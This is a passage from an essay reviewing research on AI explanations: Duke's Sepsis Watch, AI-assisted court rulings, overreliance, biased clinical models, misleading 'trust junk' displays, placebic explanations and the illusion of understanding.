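Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had to deal with this gap when it introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in late 2018. In sepsis, an infection leads to organ failure or death unless doctors treat it in time. Sepsis Watch uses a deep learning model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical records. Sendak, Elish and colleagues, who developed and evaluated the tool, described the project in *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020). In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins described the work that hospital staff did around the tool.

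Doctors at Duke had learned to ignore earlier automatic warnings about sepsis because they came too often. So the hospital gave the new tool to its rapid response nurses, who normally help when a patient elsewhere in the hospital suddenly gets worse. A nurse watched the list of patients on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about those at high risk. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis.

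The tool showed a level of risk without giving reasons for it, and doctors wanted reasons. The nurses who phoned them had usually not seen the patient, so they began to read the patient's chart before calling so they could point to something specific, such as an abnormal test result. They learned to call when the doctor was less busy. They also had to be tactful, since nurses at the hospital didn't usually phone doctors to suggest a diagnosis. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new tool had disrupted the usual way of working and the nurses had to mend it.

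The nurses did much of what Miller describes. They picked one or two causes, considered what the doctor already knew, and could answer follow-up questions. But their explanations were not necessarily faithful to the model. The nurse found the abnormal test result in the chart, and it may have had little to do with the model's estimate. This is less dangerous than an invented reason in a refusal letter, because the test result was real and the doctor could examine the patient. Still, a nurse who searches an ill person's chart for signs of sepsis will often find some, even when the model has raised a false alarm.

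Sendak and colleagues concluded that making the model interpretable mattered less than working closely with the staff, respecting their judgment and continuing to ask for feedback. They argued that doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. The case shows that a hospital can use an unexplained score if people do enough work around it. But the nurses never had a faithful explanation, so we can't tell how much better they would have done with one. Elish contributed to both accounts, so they are not independent.

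### Whose purpose does it serve?

At Duke, everyone on the phone shared the goal of treating the right patients. In other settings, the people who give an explanation and those who receive it want different things. Martens and colleagues list both getting people to accept a system and revealing its errors among the purposes of explanations. These two purposes can conflict, as the newsgroup classifier showed. Martens and colleagues also warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability".

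Courts are a good place to look for this conflict. Barry notes that courts already use AI for sentencing in the US, Taiwan and Malaysia, and that a German court uses it to prepare template text for judgments on air passengers' claims. But in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, participants rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants rated judges who used AI higher than white and Hispanic participants did, perhaps because they saw AI as a limit on biased judges. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people also considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the difference shrank if the AI judge held a hearing or gave a more interpretable decision.

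Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied how explanations affect people who lose in court. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is confidence that the process is reliable, and affective trust is emotional confidence in it.

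| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Explanations raised cognitive trust by 1.4 points, a large increase on a scale of this length. The intention to appeal fell by less than a point and stayed above the middle of the scale in every group. The rulings were imagined, and a real appeal costs money and takes months, so stated intentions are only a rough guide to what people would do.

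The researchers think explanations raised trust by making the process seem fairer. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says a court that explains its decision signals that it respects people's need to understand it. But the researchers assigned only the explanations, not how respected people felt. People who trusted the court more for some other reason may also have said they felt more respected, so the percentages are weaker evidence than the scores in the table.

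Real defendants show a similar pattern when no AI is involved. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* examined Dutch criminal cases and found that defendants who felt the court had treated them fairly trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the outcome. The correlations were moderately strong. However, a person who gets a lighter sentence than they expected may call the hearing fair for that reason.

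### Fewer appeals, for better or worse

A court could reasonably welcome the results. Some people appeal because nobody has told them why they lost, and once they know, they may see that the ruling was right. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said that with an explanation "you might realize that there is no reason for you to appeal". Not appealing would save the person money and leave the courts more time for other cases. Explaining a ruling also shows people respect, which they are owed even if the result stays the same.

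But another participant in the same study said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." If explanations helped people find mistakes, some of those with wrong rulings should become more likely to appeal. An average over everyone can hide whether this happens. Suppose that 100 people lose in court, that 20 of the rulings are wrong, and that 60 people would appeal if they got no explanation. (All of these numbers are invented.)

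| | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| The explanation reassures everyone equally | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| The explanation helps people find mistakes | 18 | 27 | 45 |

Appeals fall by a quarter in both of the last two rows, but three more wrong rulings stand than before in one row and six fewer in the other. The Dublin results could fit either row, because the groups received different explanations but did not differ in whether the ruling was right.

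One result favours the less welcome interpretation. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations that use AI, distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation built and used a system with proper care, from outcome-based ones, which give the reasons for a particular result in everyday language. Only an outcome-based explanation tells people much about their own case. Yet in the Dublin study, hearing how the AI worked in general lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for hearing how it had reached the particular recommendation. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on having information that would help people check the ruling.

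This isn't conclusive, because a good account of how a court tests its AI can be a fair reason to expect a correct ruling, just as a laboratory's safety record is a reason to believe a blood test. But a court whose explanations reduce appeals can't assume that the appeals it avoided were unfounded. Repeating the experiment with a mistake in half of the rulings could show whether people who received an explanation were more likely to appeal against the mistaken ones.

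## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

People make better decisions with an explained AI system than alone, but nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments in which people chose between set answers. People with explained AI scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no AI (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, 4,589 participants) and 0.09 higher than people who got the AI's advice without an explanation (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants).

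A standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. If it were 10 percentage points of accuracy, an invented but plausible figure, people given AI advice with an explanation would score about 5 points higher than people working alone. They would score about 0.9 of a point higher than people given the advice without an explanation.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated the experiments for risk of bias from flaws in how researchers assigned people to groups, dropped participants or chose which results to report. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the gain was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true effect could be zero. In the comparison with unaided people, however,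 gains were somewhat larger in experiments with a lower risk of bias, though the difference could easily be chance.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain over advice alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these figures are too uncertain to rank. Five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement between experiments, and leaving them out barely changed the average gain.

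### What an average can hide

An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help in some cases and do harm in others.

In an invented task with 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 80. Without explanations, people accept 85% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, those rates rise to 95% and 60%. Because each case has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the case right.

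| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 84 |

With these explanations, people made more correct decisions overall because they accepted more of the right advice. But they also caught fewer errors, accepting 12 pieces of wrong advice instead of 8, when appropriate reliance would mean accepting none. A researcher who counted only correct decisions would miss this increase in overreliance.

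If the same people used an AI that was right in only 50 of the 100 cases, and behaved exactly as before, they would make on average 42.5 + 30 = 72.5 correct decisions without explanations and 47.5 + 20 = 67.5 with them. The same explanations would now do harm. Explanations add 10 correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and remove 20 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, so they help only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

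Researchers can tell whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately only if they count responses to right and wrong advice separately, and many don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The studies tried various ways to improve it, including explanations. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the results are weak evidence about doctors or loan officers.

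### When the AI is no better than the person

Many of the early successes for explanations came from tasks where the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies, and in all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that good, almost anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it any better.

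So Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people, using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME picked out the words that had most influenced the answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote or condensed short arguments, because no automatic method gave reasonable results.

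On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When the words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. No explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence in any of the tasks. For the reviews, the researchers also tried phrases that one of them had chosen by hand. These did no better than the phrases LIME chose automatically, so the poor quality of LIME's explanations can't be the only reason they didn't help.

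On the beer reviews and the law questions, as in the invented example, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better than people with only a confidence score, even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to see, and that seeing them made people more careful. Participants had a chance to learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right, which is feedback most loan officers don't get.

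The researchers also tried to make people more careful when the AI was unsure. If its confidence was below a set level, the screen highlighted the words supporting both answers rather than one. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. This may be because the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews that fell below the level in each set of 50. A person who rejected all 25 answers would catch 7 errors and make 18 new ones, so general suspicion doesn't help much unless people can also tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

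### A formula that made an error harder to see

If these results are due to the explanations being post-hoc, people should do better with an interpretable model, whose actual rule they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the screen presented the model.

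People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to copy its predictions.

More surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected its error on an unusual apartment less than people who couldn't. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which scaled the New York prices down to typical American ones.

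In the third experiment, however, the formula made no difference to how well participants corrected the model's mistakes. They had estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues guessed that people who price an apartment themselves look at it carefully, while people who start with a formula are too busy with the numbers to notice that three bathrooms is odd. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the formula. The warning removed this difference and led people to correct the error more overall.

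Nobody tracked where participants were looking, so information overload remains a guess, but it fits the results of all four experiments. It also suggests simple remedies, such as having a lender's software flag unusual applications or asking loan officers for their own view before showing them the score.

The formula was still useful to the researchers, who chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and could see that it would go wrong there. With a black box, finding such a case would have taken much more work. The visible formula helped people find the model's faults, but it didn't help people price the next apartment. In the invented lender's office, an auditor with a free afternoon may notice that the rule takes off 8 points for every missed payment, whatever the reason, but an officer with four minutes for each case probably won't.

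### When checking is cheap

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with maze tasks. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often accept wrong advice because they decide that getting the answer right isn't worth the effort of checking. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation gives them no reason to check.

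In the experiments, 731 people had to say which of four possible exits from each maze was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone in a pilot test. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path didn't noticeably reduce overreliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it did, and people's accuracy also rose. Solving a maze that size takes a lot of work, whereas following a coloured line and looking for a wall takes much less. The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, although it contained the same information. In the version that made errors most obvious, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a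 wrong exit in this version, though only 15 people saw it.

In another experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when offered 50 cents. This suggests that overreliance is not a fixed weakness of the human mind. Experiments with badly paid online workers may therefore overstate how often people accept wrong advice in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences for them.

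It is less clear how far this carries over to other decisions, because a maze solution is unusually easy to check. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Few real explanations let people check the answer this way. A loan officer who sees −12 for missed payments can check the record with a phone call, but nothing on the screen can prove whether the applicant would repay the loan.

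### Clinicians and a biased model

Some of the most important tests involve experts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians first diagnosed two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, half from a standard model and half from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

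The biased models used misleading shortcuts. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. For the model that relied on age, the map highlighted signs such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. In principle, clinicians who saw this map had enough information to spot the problem.

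| Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The 9.1-point fall is the difference between clinicians who saw the biased model with its explanations and clinicians who had no AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Reviews often quote only this figure, which makes it look as if the explanations caused the harm. Clinicians who saw the biased model with explanations did 2.3 points better than those who saw it without them, though the difference was not statistically significant (the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2).

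The experiment shows clearly that a biased model misleads clinicians, but it shows much less about whether explanations help. The interval for their effect ranges from a small harm to a benefit that would have undone more than half of the damage. It does rule out that these heat maps come close to solving the problem. If a hospital relied on them to protect patients from a biased model, its clinicians' accuracy would still fall by 9 points, on the best estimate.

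Studies of ordinary, unbiased systems also find that clinicians benefit from the advice but gain little more from the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heat maps. When an explanation led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time, which offset a good part of the benefit from the other changes. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations produced no significant further improvement, but it did increase the clinicians' trust.

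### Why the results differ

Explanations often fail to improve decisions largely because they take too much effort to check. People took about 17 seconds to read and judge a beer review. Checking a few highlighted words against the rest of the review would hardly have been faster, so the highlights saved them no effort and mostly served as an argument for the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment in which an AI estimated a meal's calories from a photo and listed the ingredients as its explanation. Adding up the calories of each ingredient is about as hard as guessing the total.

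Checking was even harder for the clinicians because it took several steps of reasoning about machine learning. They had to notice that the heat map was highlighting bone, work out that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut for detecting pneumonia.

The AI's accuracy also matters. If explanations mainly make people accept more advice, they will look helpful in tests with a very accurate AI and harmful in tests with a poor one. A hospital could therefore test a model with explanations on its own patients and find that doctors do better with it. The same model could later make the doctors' decisions worse for patients on whom it is less accurate, even if they treat the explanations as they did before.

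Expertise has a less predictable effect. It can help by giving people something to compare an explanation with. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Experts who had seen how the AI reached its predictions became better at judging their own performance, and they handed over more tasks and chose them better. But this only happened when the AI's logic differed from their own. The explanations seem to have worked by making overconfident people doubt themselves, though they sometimes also lowered the confidence of people who were doing well. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, medical expertise didn't protect clinicians from a fault that had more to do with machine learning than with lung disease.

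Explanations can also have opposing effects on the same person. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and counted how often they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which by itself went with fewer of these mistakes. But they also went with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold it responsible for the decision, both of which went with more mistakes. The study assigned explanations at random but only measured people's attitudes, so it is less certain that the attitudes caused the mistakes.

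This account of the conflicting results is plausible, but nobody has tested all of it together. Haag wanted to check whether the AI's accuracy or people's knowledge of AI changed the effect of explanations, but couldn't because most of the studies either didn't report these factors or varied too little in them. He also had to group all unexplained advice together, whether or not people saw a confidence score. This could matter quite a lot, because Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence score did as well as any explanation.

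### Judging an explanation by the decision it should improve

If explanations can help or harm depending on the task, it makes little sense to ask whether an explanation method works in general. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes a proposal, developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, that anyone who introduces a new method should say which decision it is meant to improve and how people are supposed to use it. They need to specify the available actions, the uncertain fact that the best action depends on, what the person knows when choosing, and a rule for scoring the result. For the loan officer, the actions are to approve or refuse, the uncertain fact is whether the applicant would repay, and the score might be the lender's profit.

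A perfectly rational officer who knew everything in the file, and how it relates to repayment, would gain nothing from most explanations. A feature attribution is calculated from the applicant's details and the model's output, so it can't contain any information about the applicant that they don't. But real people miss things. In the maze experiment, the highlighted path also contained nothing that a perfect solver couldn't have worked out from the maze, yet it helped ordinary people with a 50-by-50 grid.

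Hullman and her colleagues use the ideal decision-maker as a yardstick for everyone else, with three measures of an explanation's value:

- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the details of each case than by making the same choice every time.
- The potential complementary value is how much those details could add to the judgments that people already make.
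- The behavioural value is the improvement that researchers actually see when they give people the explanation in a randomised experiment.

Suppose that 90 of a lender's 100 applicants would repay, and that the score is the number of correct decisions. Approving everyone would be right 90 times. If the best possible use of the files would be right 92 times, the theoretic value is 2 decisions per 100. If the officers' own judgments, used as well as possible, would already be right 91 times, the potential complementary value is 1. An experiment in this office would almost certainly find that explanations make no difference, and researchers would learn almost nothing about the explanations from that result. They should therefore calculate both ceilings on improvement before they recruit anyone. If both are high and people still don't improve, the explanation or the training is probably at fault.

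Few of the experiments above report such ceilings, so some of the small effects in Haag's meta-analysis may come from tasks where there was little to gain. Confidence scores also look more useful under the proposal. People can read how likely the AI is to be right directly from a well-calibrated score, but have to work it out themselves from a feature attribution. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count information about uncertainty as explanation.

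A scoring rule can leave out something important, though. One reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the AI rejected a trans applicant because being trans reduced the applicant's job security. The officer might approve the loan for that reason. If the score counts only repayments, the explanation may have made the decision worse, but many people would say it did what an explanation should. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases like this, where the score itself is wrong, but she complained that most research on explanations is vague about its goals even when the right score is obvious.

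## Why can an explanation raise trust without good grounds?

An explanation can raise people's trust in a model without containing any information about whether the model deserves it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that nobody should trust. It predicted who would pass the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers. Its only rule was to predict that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

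The model was 93.7% accurate, but 94.8% of the candidates passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate. For every 1,000 candidates, the model must have wrongly failed 11 more Black men than it correctly failed.

### A bad model on an impressive screen

Participants looked at eight candidates, each with the model's prediction, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The groups differed only in how much else they saw:

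- 28 people saw the candidate's details and a note on where the model came from, which named the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed it.
- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of the three most similar past candidates.

Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair. For example, the profiles of past candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which would have been more revealing because the model predicted that all the Black men among them would fail. Correll and colleagues call such unhelpful material "trust junk", a term from earlier work by Wall and colleagues.

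People with the fullest screen agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people with the barest screen, averaging 25.3 on the trust questions against 16.8. Nobody worked out the rule, though three people got partway, for instance by naming race together with family income. Their mistake is understandable, because the screen listed many facts about each candidate as if the model used them all. Of the 28 people with the barest screen, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more.

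With fewer than 30 people per group, these averages are rough. The experiment also doesn't show that trust rises with every added item, since the accuracy statistics alone made no clear difference. The fullest screen differed in content as well as amount, so the past candidates may have affected trust more than the clutter did. They were also useful for some purposes. If three people with similar grades passed, that is some reason to expect this candidate to pass, and the model predicted a pass for everyone except Black men.

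The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the extra material raised agreement and trust, but only a hint that it made the model look less biased. Participants answered four questions about fairness on seven-point scales, and only the one about race showed a significant difference, with an average of 3.9 for the barest screen and 4.8 for each of the others. The ratings for gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics differed in the same direction, but these differences could be chance. Even if the extra material had no effect, at least one of four independent questions would pass the usual test of significance about 19% of the time.

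### Reasons that say nothing

An explanation may raise trust because people respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. The classic evidence comes from an experiment at a university copying machine, reported by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Someone asked 120 people for permission to use the machine first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard either "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person asked.

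| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The researchers called the empty reason "placebic", after the placebo. They concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to small favours when given any reason, and that they start to think once a favour inconveniences them.

This famous result comes from a very small sample. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed after the empty reason and 9 of 15 after no reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, estimates the gap at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, and considers the study too noisy to be useful. He also describes experiments from 1985 in which Folkes failed to reproduce the result. People at copiers agreed less often when the reason was "I don't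 want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one usually attached to their study.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty, or "placebic", explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten got placebic ones, in which the app asked for her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

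Nobody who got no explanation chose the salad, while four people did with real explanations and four with placebic ones. Two people who got no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Agreement was still stronger with real explanations, as six people in that group agreed strongly, compared with three in the placebic group.

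With groups of ten, this is effectively a pilot study. If placebic explanations had no effect, a gap of four salads to none would still turn up about 9% of the time. The text about lunch also had some content. It promised the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the promise could sway someone planning a diet. Eiband and colleagues sensibly suggest that later research compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether the content of an explanation or just its presence made the difference.

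Other studies of empty or unfaithful explanations have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which placebic explanations raised trust if people thought they came from a human, but not if they thought they came from a machine. In another, people did better on chess puzzles after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones, so content matters when people have to use it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations of the AI's answer that were plausible but unfaithful. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. Bad explanations can evidently make people less willing to follow an AI, perhaps more easily when they have their own opinions, as most people do about songs.

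### The illusion of understanding

An explanation with real content can also mislead people about how much they have learned from it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. In their method, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, people rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then explained step by step how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanism themselves. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found it in experts as well as novices.

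People may think they understand a model better than they do because they confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio waves carry music. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that missed payments lower the score may feel that they know how the model works. Gaps in this kind of understanding are also hard to notice, whereas people know at once when they can't name a capital city.

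Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people who read SHAP values overestimate how well they understand a model. They asked 107 people online to imagine lending money through a website, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time and could load more or invent a borrower to test. Coloured cells showed the SHAP values, which are how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at five points during the study.

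| When participants rated their understanding | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test on its predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

SHAP explanations made people feel they understood the model better, but on average people answered only 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would have got about 1.87 right. After seeing their results, people rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

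The test was hard, though, because most questions required people to place the predicted risk in the right band of 20 percentage points, and an answer one band out got no credit. Some of the final drop may therefore reflect disappointment with a strict test. Everyone saw the SHAP values before the test, so the experiment can't show how much people learned from them. It does show that people's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their scores, and that most of them didn't discover this until they saw their marks.

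Writing an explanation was enough to lower the confidence of some people in a second group. These 40 people were recruited through a university and did the study by video call with a researcher present. Their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they described the model in writing. They had also spent almost ten minutes exploring the SHAP values, compared with under four minutes for the people online. A bank could similarly ask its loan officers to predict a few of the model's scores before letting them rely on their understanding of it.

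### Judging the model by its explanation

People often can't inspect a model, but they can see whether its explanation looks sensible, so they may judge the model by its explanation. Correll and colleagues cite Cabitza and others, who call this the "XAI halo effect". The effect can lower trust as well as raise it. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues had people use an image classifier and then estimate its accuracy. People significantly underestimated the accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of what they had seen the classifier do.

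A model can predict well from patterns that no person would use, and a faithful explanation of such a model will look odd. An unfaithful explanation that highlights what a person would have looked at may look better and earn the model more trust. Martens and colleagues warn that badly chosen explanations can lead people to doubt outputs that would have helped them.

The halo also appears with language models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and some people also saw the model's reasoning trace. When these people said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they said it hadn't. But their verdicts were right less often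 when they felt helped (55.8%) than when they didn't (66.7%), so feeling helped was no sign that the answer was right. These figures don't prove that liking the trace caused the trust, since people may have called a trace helpful partly because they already believed the answer.

### Experts and their tools

Even data scientists can trust explanation tools too much, as Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They watched 11 data scientists use two standard tools to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed another 197. One tool was the SHAP software, and the other fits a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can inspect the curves one by one. The data scientists tended to take both tools' charts at face value instead of using them to find problems, and few could accurately describe what the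 charts showed.

Harmanpreet Kaur and other colleagues followed this up in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), an experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those who had the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. They saved time by stopping before they had the right answer. A tidy chart can quickly make an answer seem good enough, and the researchers put the early stopping down to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for such an answer.

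Engineers have used such tools to find real faults in models, as with the newsgroup classifier, so the charts do contain useful information. But a lender may rely on its data scientists to catch anything misleading in an explanation before it reaches loan officers or customers, and the findings undermine this common safeguard. If the data scientists also take the charts at face value, a mistake can pass through the whole organisation even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

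### Harm by design and by accident

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) separates these cases by intention. A dark pattern is a design meant to trick users, while an explainability pitfall is a harmful effect of an explanation that nobody intended or expected. The paper's example is the experiment with three robots from an earlier section. The researchers showed the unlabelled numbers in good faith and did not foresee that people would take them as a sign of intelligence. Someone who knew about this reaction could exploit it by displaying made-up numbers, which would turn the pitfall into a dark pattern.

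Correll and colleagues designed their screen to mislead, but they modelled parts of it on real explanation tools. A conscientious engineer trying to be thorough might have built something similar, with the same effect on the reader.

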